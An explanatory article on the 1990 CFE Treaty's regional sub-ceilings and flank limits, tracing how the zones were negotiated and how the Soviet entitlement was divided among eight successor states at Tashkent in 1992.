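# Regional sub-ceilings, flank limits and the adaptation of the CFE Treaty

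## What the CFE Treaty limited and why location mattered

Sixteen NATO members and six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990. The treaty capped the number of tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each bloc could hold between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains. It also capped the number of tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces that each bloc could have in particular parts of that area.

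The treaty helped destroy between 50,000 and more than 70,000 weapons, according to estimates in Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The limits by location proved harder to sustain than the totals. Negotiators had designed them for a Europe divided between two alliances, but both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union dissolved before the treaty entered into force.

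### The two blocs and the fear of surprise attack

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both kept large, combat-ready armies and air forces in Central Europe. The region had faced the threat of a continental war since the Berlin Blockade of 1948, according to an official US history in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Treaty and the Mission*. The Eastern side had more ground equipment. At signature, the Warsaw Pact states declared 33,191 tanks to NATO's 25,091, 42,949 armoured combat vehicles to 34,453, and 26,953 artillery pieces to 20,620, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*. Negotiators worried most about what the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* calls a "blitzkrieg-type offensive", a fast armoured thrust that breaks through before the defender can bring up reserves.

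An earlier attempt to reduce this danger had failed. From 1973 to February 1989 the two alliances negotiated in Vienna over troop numbers in Central Europe. According to NTI, a US security organisation, they reached a preliminary figure of 700,000 ground troops on each side but never a treaty. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which sent the CFE Treaty to the US Senate, attributed this to the failure to find workable and verifiable limits on manpower. The new negotiation opened in March 1989, covered the whole of Europe, and aimed to limit heavy weapons instead of troops.

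The treaty's mandate set three objectives: a stable balance of forces at lower levels, an end to disparities that threatened stability, and, as a high priority, an end to the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. Equal totals remove the disparities but do much less to prevent surprise attack, because an attacker needs superiority only at the place where it attacks. Suppose each side holds 20,000 tanks. One spreads them from Norway to Turkey and has 7,500 near a certain stretch of border, and the other quietly moves 15,000 there. The second side then outnumbers the defender two to one along that stretch without exceeding its total.

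The parties therefore added sub-ceilings, which limited how much of a total could be in particular geographical zones. The White House said they were meant to thin out forces on the central front and prevent build-ups on the flanks, the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. Without a flank limit, a bloc could in theory have concentrated all its treaty-limited equipment on the flanks, according to the US government's legal analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*. Planners were particularly worried about an encirclement from the north or south (Simonet 2025, *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*).

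A zone limit makes it a breach to mass more armour in an area than the treaty permits, although it cannot physically stop tanks from moving there. The other side can therefore object before any attack begins, provided it has some way of counting. If the treaty limited only total holdings, massing armour near a border would be lawful and could pass for an exercise.

### What counted

The treaty's five categories are together called treaty-limited equipment. The table gives the core of each definition and the main ceilings.

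| Category | Core of the definition | Ceiling per bloc | Of which in active units | Ceiling for any one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Tracked, at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a fully rotating gun of at least 75 mm | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Armoured personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
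| Artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 100 mm and above | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | Fixed-wing or variable-geometry aircraft armed to engage targets; primary trainers excluded | 6,800 | no limit | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | Helicopters with guided weapons and an integrated aiming system | 2,000 | no limit | 1,500 |

Of the 30,000 armoured combat vehicles each bloc could hold, no more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament combat vehicles. These two types carry cannon or guns and advance with the tanks, whereas personnel carriers mainly move troops. The sub-ceiling was meant to reduce the offensive potential of mechanised formations. If a bloc used its full allowance, at least 12,000 of the vehicles had to be personnel carriers.

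The drafters also tried to cover weapons that did not yet exist. Their definition of a tank first describes in general terms what a tank does, then gives the weight and calibre, and the general description takes precedence. A future vehicle with a smaller but more capable gun might therefore still count as a tank if the parties agreed. They extended the definition to wheeled vehicles specifically to cover the Italian Centauro, which was then still in development.

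Aircraft were the hardest category to agree on. NATO wanted to count any aircraft able to deliver munitions, while the Soviet side wanted to sort aircraft by mission and exclude defensive interceptors and combat aircraft used as trainers. In September 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, was still saying publicly that aircraft might be left out of the treaty. Within weeks he and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed on a limit of 5,150 combat aircraft for any single country, and the negotiators in Vienna then set a limit of 6,800 per bloc. These figures excluded land-based naval aircraft, which a separate political declaration limited to 430 per bloc and 400 for any one country.

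All equipment of the five types inside the treaty area counted unless it fell under one of seven exceptions. These included items still in manufacture, items used only for research, museum pieces, and equipment crossing the area for no more than seven days on its way elsewhere. Soon after signature the Soviet Union claimed a further exception for the ground equipment of its naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and strategic rocket forces. Such an exception would have undermined the limits, because a state could have removed a tank from the count by transferring it to the navy. The other 21 signatories rejected the claim, and the dispute delayed ratification for several months. In June 1991 the Soviet Union made a separate, legally binding commitment to keep its holdings within every treaty limit, counting the equipment of its naval infantry, coastal defence and civil defence forces.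 The rocket forces' equipment was given separate limits.

### The area and the groups

The treaty's limits applied within an "area of application", which covered the parties' European land from the Atlantic to the Urals, including islands as remote as Svalbard and the Azores. The area excluded part of south-eastern Turkey, beyond a line drawn through named towns, and in the Soviet Union it ended at the Ural River and the Caspian Sea. Canada and the United States have no territory inside the area, but the equipment they kept in Europe counted towards the limits.

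Neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact was in law a party to the CFE Treaty, although people commonly speak of each alliance's ceiling. The text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in full, refers to two "groups of States Parties". It lists their members by name, according to whether a state had signed the Treaty of Warsaw of 1955 or one of the two Western treaties of 1948 and 1949. As a result, when the Pact ceased to exist as a military alliance on 31 March 1991, the obligations of its former members continued unchanged. Hungary and Poland had anticipated such a change and insisted that the preamble affirm a state's right to be, or not to be, party to a treaty of alliance. The treaty provided for an extraordinary conference if a state announced that it was leaving its group or joining the other one, but did not specify how the limits should then change.

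### Dividing the total, and the rule of one third

If a group of states limited to 20,000 tanks acquires one more, it is legally unclear which state has broken the treaty. The negotiators first met this problem with the Europe-wide figure of 40,000 tanks, which they had planned to put in a binding article. One surplus tank anywhere would then have put all 22 states, including the United States, in violation, so they moved the figure to the preamble, where it expresses an aim.

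The members of each group divided the group's total among themselves and notified the other parties of the result, so each state was responsible only for its own share. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI* lists the notified shares. In the Western group, Germany was allowed 4,166 tanks, the United States 4,006 and Turkey 2,795, while Iceland and Luxembourg were allowed none. NATO's shares totalled 19,142 tanks, below the permitted 20,000. The Eastern group allocated its full 20,000, including 13,150 to the Soviet Union.

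A state could change its share with 90 days' notice. If an increase would push the bloc over one of its limits, another member had to reduce its share by the same amount, either beforehand or at the same time. A state that held fewer tanks than its share allowed did not thereby entitle other members to hold more. The system was therefore quite flexible within a bloc, but it had no mechanism for transferring allowances between blocs.

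Article VI also set a limit known as the sufficiency rule, under which no single state could hold more than about one third of the equipment permitted to both blocs together. For tanks, the parties rounded a third of 40,000 down to 13,300. The fraction is higher for aircraft and helicopters, at about 38 per cent by the figures in the table. The White House said openly that in practice the rule would affect only the Soviet Union, whose forces in the area had historically far exceeded every one of these figures except the one for attack helicopters. Article VI applied however each group divided its equipment among its members, so the Soviet Union's allies could not have raised its limit above 13,300 tanks by transferring their own shares to it.

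### Active units and storage

How quickly a tank can attack depends partly on where it is and partly on whether a crew is assigned to it. Each bloc therefore had to keep some of its permitted ground equipment out of active units and in designated permanent storage sites. A bloc that held all the equipment it was permitted had to store 3,500 tanks, 2,700 armoured combat vehicles and 3,000 artillery pieces.

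The parties counted any tank outside a designated storage site as active, even if it was in another kind of depot, but never formally defined an active unit. Each designated site had to have a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates. It could not contain firing ranges or training areas, and only guards, operating staff and maintenance crews could be stationed there. Except when taking out small numbers of items for repair, a state had to give 42 days' notice before removing equipment and return it within another 42 days. A bloc could have no more than 550 tanks out on such notice at one time.

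The official US analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* gives two reasons for the storage scheme. Stored equipment is less ready for combat, which reduces the ability to launch a surprise attack. The United States also wanted to keep the large stocks it had placed in Germany for troops who would fly in during a crisis, and NATO designed the rules partly to protect them. However, according to the same analysis, nothing prevented a state from putting a storage site next to an active unit. Storage mostly gave the other side time, six weeks if the owner respected the notice period.

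### Zones for ground equipment only

The zone limits applied to tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery. Aircraft and helicopters could be based anywhere in the area of application, because they were so mobile that zone limits would have been extremely hard to implement and verify. So the treaty restrained the massing of armour much more tightly than the massing of air power.

The zones were nested and centred on Germany, and the flanks were the part of the largest zone that lay outside the second-largest. The innermost zone had the tightest ceiling, 7,500 tanks in active units for each bloc. Like the overall totals, the zone limits applied to each bloc as a whole, but each state had to notify the others how much of its share it assigned to each zone, so that they could tell who was responsible if a bloc exceeded a zone limit.

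### Who could change the rules

Any party could propose an amendment, but it took effect only after every party had approved it and then ratified it under its own constitution. The number of parties rose from 22 to 30 as the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up, so more states could block an amendment.

Day-to-day questions went to the Joint Consultative Group, a body in Vienna in which every party has a seat. According to OSCE's *Joint Consultative Group*, its tasks include resolving ambiguities, settling technical questions, looking into disputes and considering ways to make the treaty work better. It decides by consensus, meaning no representative objects. It could update the lists of equipment types itself, but anything beyond minor administrative or technical improvements had to go through the amendment procedure.

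This made some parts of the treaty much easier to change than others. A state could adjust its national share in three months with the help of an ally, but redrawing a zone or changing the membership of a group required the consent of every party, including the states that the old line protected. A state could also withdraw on 150 days' notice. The parties had in effect made the limits by location among the hardest provisions to revise, shortly before the political map of Europe changed.

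The main dates are these:

- **1990:** Twenty-two states sign the treaty in Paris on 19 November.
- **1992:** Eight successor states divide the Soviet entitlement in May. The parties apply the treaty provisionally from July, and it formally enters into force on 9 November. The ceilings themselves bind from 17 November 1995, after a reduction period of 40 months, as the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH (1997) records.
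- **1996:** The parties agree the Flank Document in May, making the flank zone smaller without raising its numerical limits.
- **1999:** The parties sign an agreement in Istanbul on 19 November to replace bloc and zone limits with national and territorial ones. It never enters into force.
- **2007:** Russia suspends its implementation of the treaty on 12 December.
- **2023:** Russia's withdrawal takes effect on 7 November, and NATO announces the same day that its members will suspend the treaty's operation.

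## Setting the zones and their numbers in 1990

Article IV of the CFE Treaty sets ceilings for four nested areas of Europe, and Article V adds a ceiling for the flanks.

The negotiators wanted to reduce forces in the centre, and by 1990 the Soviet Union was already withdrawing from it. But Norway and Turkey did not want the tanks leaving Germany to be moved near their own borders. Most of the detail in the two articles concerns where withdrawn equipment could go.

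### From the centre outwards

The central zone, the innermost and smallest area, consisted of Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in the West and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland in the East. Both alliances kept their largest forces there. Germany had reunited on 3 October 1990, so the former East Germany was now part of a Western group member. The Soviet tanks that remained there still counted against the Eastern ceiling, because the treaty counted each tank by its owner and location.

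A middle zone included all of this territory, plus Britain, Denmark, France and Italy and the Soviet Union's Baltic, Byelorussian, Carpathian and Kiev military districts. These districts, which were regional commands of the Soviet armed forces, covered the Baltic republics, Belarus and most of Ukraine.

A large zone added Portugal and Spain and, on the Soviet side, the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts. Everything beyond it belonged to the flanks. The northern flank was Iceland, Norway and the Leningrad district. The southern flank was Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, the part of Turkey inside the treaty area, and the Odessa, North Caucasus and Transcaucasus districts. One ceiling covered both flanks, though they are far apart, so a bloc could lawfully have put its whole flank allowance in one of them.

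The treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists gives these limits for each bloc's ground equipment in active units:

| Area | Western territory added | Eastern territory added | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central zone | Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands | Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland | 7,500 | 11,250 | 5,000 |
| Middle zone (includes the central zone) | Britain, Denmark, France, Italy | Baltic, Byelorussian, Carpathian and Kiev districts | 10,300 | 19,260 | 9,100 |
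| Large zone (includes the middle zone) | Portugal, Spain | Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 11,800 | 21,400 | 11,000 |
| Whole area of application | The Western flank states | The Eastern flank states and districts | 16,500 | 27,300 | 17,000 |
| Flank zone alone | Greece, Iceland, Norway, Turkey | Bulgaria, Romania; Leningrad, Odessa, North Caucasus and Transcaucasus districts | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |

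The first four rows cannot be added together because the same tank counts in several of them. A NATO tank in Bavaria counts towards four ceilings, those for the central zone, the middle zone, the large zone and the whole area. A tank in France counts towards three of them, and a tank in Spain towards two. The ceilings for the central, middle and large zones add up to 29,600 tanks, according to the official US analysis reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, but each bloc could have only 16,500 in active units in the whole area. The official US history gives figures twice as high, such as 15,000 tanks for the central zone, because it counts the two blocs together.

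### The flank ceiling as a subtraction

Nested ceilings limit how much equipment can move inwards but don't stop it from moving outwards, so the flanks needed their own limit.

Article V set the flank limits as the difference between two existing ceilings, one for the whole area and one for the large zone. The whole area allowed 16,500 active tanks and the large zone 11,800, which left 4,700 for the flanks. The same subtraction gives 5,900 armoured combat vehicles (27,300 minus 21,400) and 6,000 artillery pieces (17,000 minus 11,000).

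The flank boundary therefore worked differently from the boundaries inside the large zone, because the large zone and the flank zone did not overlap and their ceilings added up exactly to the total. A bloc that wanted to field all 16,500 tanks had to reach both ceilings. If it kept only 9,000 in the large zone, it could not use the remaining 2,800 of that zone's ceiling in Norway or the Caucasus, except for the small temporary deployments that Article V allowed.

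The subtraction also made the flank ceiling tighter for some weapons than for others. A bloc could keep 35 per cent of its active artillery and 28 per cent of its active tanks in the flanks, but only 22 per cent of its active armoured combat vehicles. Russia later sought relief chiefly for armoured combat vehicles.

### How unused room could move

Inside the large zone the rule was more generous. If the Eastern states kept fewer tanks in the central zone than its ceiling of 7,500, they could hold more in the surrounding ring, meaning the part of the middle zone outside the centre. The middle zone as a whole could hold 10,300 tanks, so the ring could hold 2,800 when the centre was full and 4,300 when the centre held only 6,000. Unused allowance in the ring did not raise the central ceiling, which stayed at 7,500 even if the ring held just 1,000 tanks.

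The Soviet Union insisted on paragraph 6 of Article IV, which spells this out for the central and middle zones. Soviet troops were leaving Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Germany with their equipment, and Moscow wanted no doubt that the equipment could go to the western Soviet districts and count towards the 10,300 there. NATO then worried that a rule for one pair of zones would imply that no such right existed elsewhere. It therefore insisted on paragraph 5, which states the general principle that a bloc may fill each zone up to that zone's own limit, whether or not another zone is full.

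The national shares show how much Moscow gained from this. The Eastern states divided their allowance of 20,000 tanks in a treaty signed in Budapest on 3 November 1990, and the Soviet Union received 13,150, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991). Bulgaria and Romania, both on the flank, received 2,850 between them, which left 4,000 for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Once all Soviet units had gone home, the Eastern group could have no more than those 4,000 tanks in the central zone, and the four western Soviet districts could hold at least 6,300 in active units. A fixed allowance of 2,800 for those districts would have forced the Soviet Union to store, destroy or move further east thousands of tanks that it could otherwise keep near its western border.

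Two conditions limited the right. A state could not use a zone's spare room if doing so stopped an ally from reaching its own notified maximum. Nor could a state station forces on another's territory without its agreement, so the Soviet army could not use spare room in Hungary unless Hungary consented.

The outward rule fits the treaty's purpose as long as the danger lies in the centre. Moving a Soviet tank from Saxony to Belarus puts it further from the Rhine and gives the West more warning time. But a tank that moves away from Germany may be moving towards Norway or Turkey. This is the argument for letting states use spare allowances from an inner zone in zones further out, but not on the flank.

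### Kiev, Odessa and Leningrad

Three districts had rules of their own.

The Soviet Union could have no more than 2,250 tanks, 2,500 armoured combat vehicles and 1,500 artillery pieces in the Kiev district. These figures included stored equipment, while the other limits for the middle zone covered only active units. If the western districts together held the 6,300 active tanks worked out above, at least 4,050 of them would have had to be in the Baltic, Byelorussian and Carpathian districts. The Kiev district bordered the Odessa and North Caucasus districts, so the cap also limited how much armour could build up just outside the southern flank.

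The other two exceptions concerned storage. As a rule, a bloc could put its designated storage sites only in the large zone. A state could not therefore keep a reserve of tanks on the flank beyond the active ceiling. The Soviet Union obtained exceptions for two flank districts:

- **Odessa district:** up to 400 tanks and 500 artillery pieces in storage, and no armoured combat vehicles.
- **Southern Leningrad district:** up to 600 tanks, 400 artillery pieces and 800 armoured combat vehicles, of which at least 500 had to be personnel carriers if the allowance was full. The treaty defines this part of the district as everything south of latitude 60°15′ north, a line that runs a little north of the city of Leningrad.

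With these exceptions, the Eastern bloc could have 5,700 tanks on the flanks, 4,700 of them in active units, while NATO could have 4,700 in all. The next table shows how the Eastern states divided their ceiling. Its figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, a chapter of the official US history.

| Eastern flank equipment | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
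|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, active | 1,850 | 1,800 | 2,775 |
| Bulgaria, active | 1,475 | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| Romania, active | 1,375 | 2,100 | 1,475 |
| **Total active (the Article V ceiling)** | **4,700** | **5,900** | **6,000** |
| Soviet Union, in storage | 1,000 | 800 | 900 |

Bulgaria and Romania lay entirely within the flank zone, so all their active equipment counted there. They took up about 60 per cent of their group's flank limit for tanks and nearly 70 per cent of its limit for armoured combat vehicles. The Soviet Union had four large military districts on the flanks but could keep only 1,850 of its 13,150 permitted tanks there in active units.

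Storage inside the large zone had looser limits. The ceilings for the central and middle zones applied only to active units, so a bloc with 7,500 active tanks in the central zone could also keep its 3,500 stored tanks there, for a total of 11,000. The Warsaw Pact at first opposed NATO's wish to store equipment in Central Europe, but the two sides agreed to limit active units in each zone and send the excess to special sites.

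### The choices behind the zones

NATO had decided on regional limits before the talks began. Its opening position, announced on 8 December 1988, had four kinds of limit: an overall total, a maximum for any single country, a limit on forces stationed abroad, and regional sub-limits to prevent concentrations in any one part of Europe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification* reproduces the negotiating history that the US Senate's foreign relations committee compiled in 1991. The treaty does not limit stationed equipment and requires only the host country's consent.

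French politics partly shaped the choice between bloc and national limits. France had refused to join the earlier Vienna talks on Central Europe because it thought they would deepen the division of the continent into military blocs. NATO therefore wrote its proposals in terms of "groups" of countries, although the scheme still rested on a numerical balance between the two alliances.

National ceilings would have made it clear who had broken a limit, while a bloc ceiling gave allies more freedom to rearrange their forces. The United States could move a tank battalion from Germany to Italy, for example, without changing NATO's total in the middle zone. But under a bloc ceiling, the amount of equipment each member could hold depended on how much the others took. The Eastern states had already seen this in September 1990, when they sided with NATO against a higher maximum for any single country,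 since a larger Soviet share of the bloc's fixed total would have left less for them.

The negotiators adopted nested zones for most of Europe and in effect made the flank a separate region. Separate regions throughout, each with a fixed number, would have been simpler, since each tank would have counted against only one regional limit, and would have protected every region equally. But a withdrawal from the centre was already under way, and equipment leaving it would have used up the next region's allowance, even though NATO wanted that equipment to leave.

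The two alliances also disagreed about where to draw the lines. In May 1989 the Warsaw Pact offered a ceiling of one million troops in "zones of contact", with smaller ceilings for strike aircraft, tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). The Pact moved closer to NATO's design in June, but under its zones American equipment removed from the centre might still have had to go back across the Atlantic, while Soviet equipment could stay concentrated in the districts next to Eastern Europe. The treaty only partly removed this Soviet advantage, because it put those districts under the same middle-zone ceiling as the centre, but paragraph 6 let the Soviet Union fill much of that ceiling with equipment on its own territory.

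Even the extent of the centre was negotiable. In February 1990 the two sides agreed in Ottawa to limit American and Soviet troops to 195,000 each in a central area that included Denmark, as Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, shows, but the treaty's central zone excludes Denmark. The troop limit was dropped in September because the Soviet Union now planned to withdraw all its forces from the region.

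That withdrawal upset the balance on which the central ceiling rested. By the late summer of 1990, it appeared that NATO could keep about twice as many tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces in the centre as the Eastern side would have there. The tank shares agreed in November give nearly the same ratio, 7,500 to 4,000. On 30 August the Soviet Union proposed cutting the central ceiling to between 4,000 and 5,000 tanks, some 6,000 armoured personnel carriers and 3,500 artillery pieces. The proposed tank ceiling was between a third and almost half lower than the 7,500 that the final treaty allowed NATO.

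Another reason the flank countries disliked the proposal was that it increased their fear that Soviet forces would redeploy near their borders. The other parties did not accept it. Baker and Shevardnadze resolved the main outstanding issues in New York in early October.

### Who wanted the flank limits

Walter Slocombe, a US Defense Department official, told the Senate in 1997 that the flank limits existed mainly to address Norwegian and Turkish concerns. Norway, next to the Leningrad district, and Turkey, next to the Transcaucasus district, both feared that Soviet forces leaving Central and Eastern Europe would build up on or near their borders.

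Alliance planners had worried about this for years. In a working paper for the earlier talks, NATO (1974) examined the position of Greece, which shares a land border with Bulgaria. Soviet troops from the Carpathian, Odessa and Kiev districts could have crossed Romania to reinforce the Bulgarian army. NATO (1982) noted that Soviet forces withdrawn from Central Europe would increase the threat to the flanks if they went to the North Caucasus, Transcaucasus, Odessa, Leningrad or Baltic districts. Four of those five districts became the Soviet part of the flank zone in 1990. The Baltic district went into the middle zone, so equipment from Germany could move there under paragraph 6.

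The ceiling protected the flank states but also constrained them, because it applied to NATO too. Apart from the temporary allowance, Norway, Iceland, Greece and Turkey had to fit their own active tanks, and those of any ally that came to reinforce them, within the same limit of 4,700.

### Why Moscow accepted them

According to the official US history, President Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the flank limits in the final bargaining before signature. The best evidence about Soviet motives concerns the treaty as a whole. Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator, said in a 1994 interview, published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*, that the country needed time and resources to repair its economy. He said this required better relations with the West, and therefore cuts to the Soviet forces in Europe that the West most feared. Wilcox (2020),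 in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Russian foreign and security policy*, likewise concludes from Russian sources that Moscow sought breathing room for the economy.

Grinevsky also recalled that Shevardnadze was the only leader who really supported the treaty, and that virtually everyone else opposed giving up the Soviet military advantage. Grinevsky had argued for the policy himself, but his account would help to explain why senior officers later showed so little attachment to the flank limits. Political leaders who were prepared to overrule them had decided to accept the treaty.

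The timetable put pressure on both sides. Gorbachev had proposed a summit of European and North American leaders, and the NATO countries agreed on condition that a conventional arms treaty was ready to sign there. President George H. W. Bush said he would not attend without a treaty. In October 1990 the negotiators had only weeks left, and reopening the flank limits would have put the summit at risk.

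The limits themselves may also have looked tolerable. Moscow had secured the right to refill its western districts and the storage exceptions in Odessa and Leningrad. It could divide its 1,850 active flank tanks freely among the four districts, and if trouble broke out in the Caucasus, it could move some there from Leningrad without exceeding the ceiling. This flexibility depended on all four districts belonging to one state. The official US history records that nobody in 1990 expected the Soviet Union to collapse so soon.

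### Two blocs and one map

The negotiators already had reason to doubt that the two blocs would last. Most of the Warsaw Pact's Central European members believed that it would dissolve by the end of 1991. They kept the bloc limits and zones anyway, because Soviet troops were still leaving their territory and they did not want to risk impeding the withdrawal.

For most purposes, the Eastern group could remain a unit for counting equipment after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Its flank ceiling was more difficult, because the Soviet Union could permanently raise its own maximum there only if Bulgaria or Romania lowered theirs. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee stressed that no country had to accept a lower maximum and that the Eastern European states had no obligation to coordinate their future shares with Moscow. With the Pact gone, they also had little reason to help.

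The zones were also based on the borders of 1990. Each state's territory inside the treaty area fell within a single ring or the flank, except the Soviet Union's, which was divided between the middle zone, the large zone and the flank. The Soviet Union therefore faced different ceilings in different parts of the country. One of its borders was already in dispute, because the United States had never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The United States had to explain in its official analysis that including the Baltic district in the treaty did not change this policy.

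Soviet military districts were convenient for defining the zones because the Soviet army organised its forces by district. But they were internal administrative areas, and the treaty names them without describing their boundaries. The Soviet Union supplied a map of the districts as they stood on 19 November 1990 and deposited it with the Dutch government, the treaty's depositary. Because the date was fixed, a later reorganisation of the army could not shift a zone boundary.

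It also meant that the boundaries stayed where they were if the country around them broke up. Ukraine contained the Kiev and Carpathian districts, which were in the middle zone, and most of the Odessa district, which was on the flank. When Ukraine became independent in 1991, the boundary between the middle zone and the flank ran through its territory.

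## Dividing the Soviet entitlement among eight successor states

The Soviet Union dissolved on 25 December 1991, thirteen months after signing the CFE Treaty and before the treaty entered into force. It had declared 20,694 tanks in the treaty area at signature and could keep only 13,150, so its successors would inherit a large allowance and a duty to dispose of thousands of weapons. The treaty could not enter into force until every signatory had ratified it, so the other 21 states needed the successors to take over the Soviet obligations.

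Eight of the fifteen new states became parties: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine. Four Central Asian republics lay wholly outside the treaty area, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania refused to take part.

Each bloc had divided its total among its members, but no article of the treaty covered a member that broke up. In December 1991 American officials feared an arms race among the republics. *U.S. Fears Arms Race Among Soviet States*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted one official who expected tension between Russia, Belarus and Ukraine because each might want a share that the others thought too large.

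### One successor or eight

On 10 January 1992 most of the new states met the NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries at NATO headquarters in Brussels. The Russian representative, Vladimir Petrovskiy, argued that only Russia needed to ratify the treaty and that it would then negotiate adjustments with the other republics. This would have been quick and would have made one state responsible for the whole Soviet cap. But it would also have let Russia decide how large its neighbours' armies could be, and all the other governments rejected it.

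They decided instead that the new states in the treaty area should together take on all the Soviet obligations and divide them among themselves. By February they had defined the eight as equal successors, according to Gülnur Aybet in *The CFE Treaty: The Way Forward for Conventional Arms Control in Europe*. They also agreed to bring the treaty into force without renegotiating it and to leave any updates until later.

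Six days after the Brussels meeting, Russia proposed that it receive two-thirds of the Soviet Union's ground weapons. Its negotiator added that Russia would coordinate inspections and reductions for all the successors. Ukraine and others refused. A group of experts, most of them senior officers, spent February, March and April looking for a formula everyone could accept. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war over Nagorno-Karabakh, complained that the experts had offered them too few tanks.

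In early April the Russian parliament voted not to ratify the treaty, although the Soviet parliament had ratified it in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin responded that Russia would accept all the Soviet obligations. The American negotiator, Lynn Hansen, toured the region that month and found that all the new states wanted an agreement but the smaller ones distrusted Russia's tactics.

Zellner and Dunay (1998) argue in *When the Past Meets the Future* that such quarrels arose because the Eastern group existed only for the purposes of the treaty, whereas NATO members could settle their shares within a working alliance.

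### The Tashkent shares

The eight states agreed on the division in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, on 15 May 1992, in the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992), better known as the Tashkent Agreement. The table gives each state's maximum holdings in the treaty area and, in brackets, how many of these it could keep in active units.

| State | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
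|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,400 (4,975) | 11,480 (10,525) | 6,415 (5,105) | 3,450 | 890 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 (3,130) | 5,050 (4,350) | 4,040 (3,240) | 1,090 | 330 |
| Belarus | 1,800 (1,525) | 2,600 (2,175) | 1,615 (1,375) | 260 | 80 |
| Armenia | 220 (220) | 220 (220) | 285 (285) | 100 | 50 |
| Azerbaijan | 220 (220) | 220 (220) | 285 (285) | 100 | 50 |
| Georgia | 220 (220) | 220 (220) | 285 (285) | 100 | 50 |
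| Moldova | 210 (210) | 210 (210) | 250 (250) | 50 | 50 |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13,150 (10,500)** | **20,000 (17,920)** | **13,175 (10,825)** | **5,150** | **1,500** |

The successors' totals match the Soviet share in the Budapest *Agreement on Maximum Levels for Holdings of Conventional Arms and Equipment* (1990). Their shares of the smaller limits also add up exactly to the Soviet figures, including the 1,000 heavy armament combat vehicles and the 2,650 tanks that the Soviet Union had agreed to keep in storage.

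The agreement contains no formula, but the figures suggest that the experts took account of where the equipment already was. Ukraine and Belarus received 45 per cent of the tanks between them. The Soviet army had kept large forces in its western districts, most of which now lay in these two countries, so generous shares allowed much of the equipment to stay in place. Ukraine's limit of 4,080 tanks was close to Germany's 4,166, and Belarus could have more tanks than Poland. Russia received 52 per cent of the ground equipment instead of two-thirds, though it did get two-thirds of the combat aircraft.

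In the South Caucasus, the experts gave Georgia, Azerbaijan and Armenia equal shares rather than dividing the entitlement according to where the equipment was. In 1990 there had been 850 Soviet tanks in Georgia, 391 in Azerbaijan and 258 in Armenia, according to SIPRI's Zdzislaw Lachowski in *Arms Control in the Caucasus* (2003). A proportional division would have given Georgia more than three times as many tanks as Armenia, and Azerbaijan about 50 per cent more than Armenia, with which it was at war. Equal shares avoided ranking the three states, but each received much less than the Soviet army had kept on its territory.

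A ceiling did not give a state any weapons. According to Lachowski, Russia held that accepting ceilings for the three Caucasus states did not mean it had recognised them as owners of the treaty-limited equipment on their soil, a position it did not take towards Ukraine and Belarus. In 1992 Georgia reported only 77 tanks, about a third of its limit.

Kazakhstan's zero applied only to the part of the country west of the Ural River. The rest lay outside the treaty area, so Kazakhstan could keep any number of tanks there. It still had to ratify the treaty and could delay its entry into force for everyone else.

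### Russia's part of the flank quota

The successors also had to divide the Soviet Union's quota for the flank zone. Russia kept two of the four Soviet flank districts, Leningrad and the North Caucasus. The Odessa district now lay in Ukraine and Moldova, and the Transcaucasus district in Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia.

| Flank equipment | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
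| Russia, active | 700 | 580 | 1,280 |
| Ukraine, active | 280 | 350 | 390 |
| Moldova, active | 210 | 210 | 250 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia, active (each) | 220 | 220 | 285 |
| **Total active** | **1,850** | **1,800** | **2,775** |
| Russia, in storage | 600 | 800 | 400 |
| Ukraine, in storage | 400 | 0 | 500 |

The Tashkent Agreement sets Russia's flank limits at 1,300 tanks, 1,380 armoured combat vehicles and 1,680 artillery pieces, including equipment in storage. Subtracting the stored equipment leaves the active figures in the table, the same figures Slocombe gave the US Senate in 1997.

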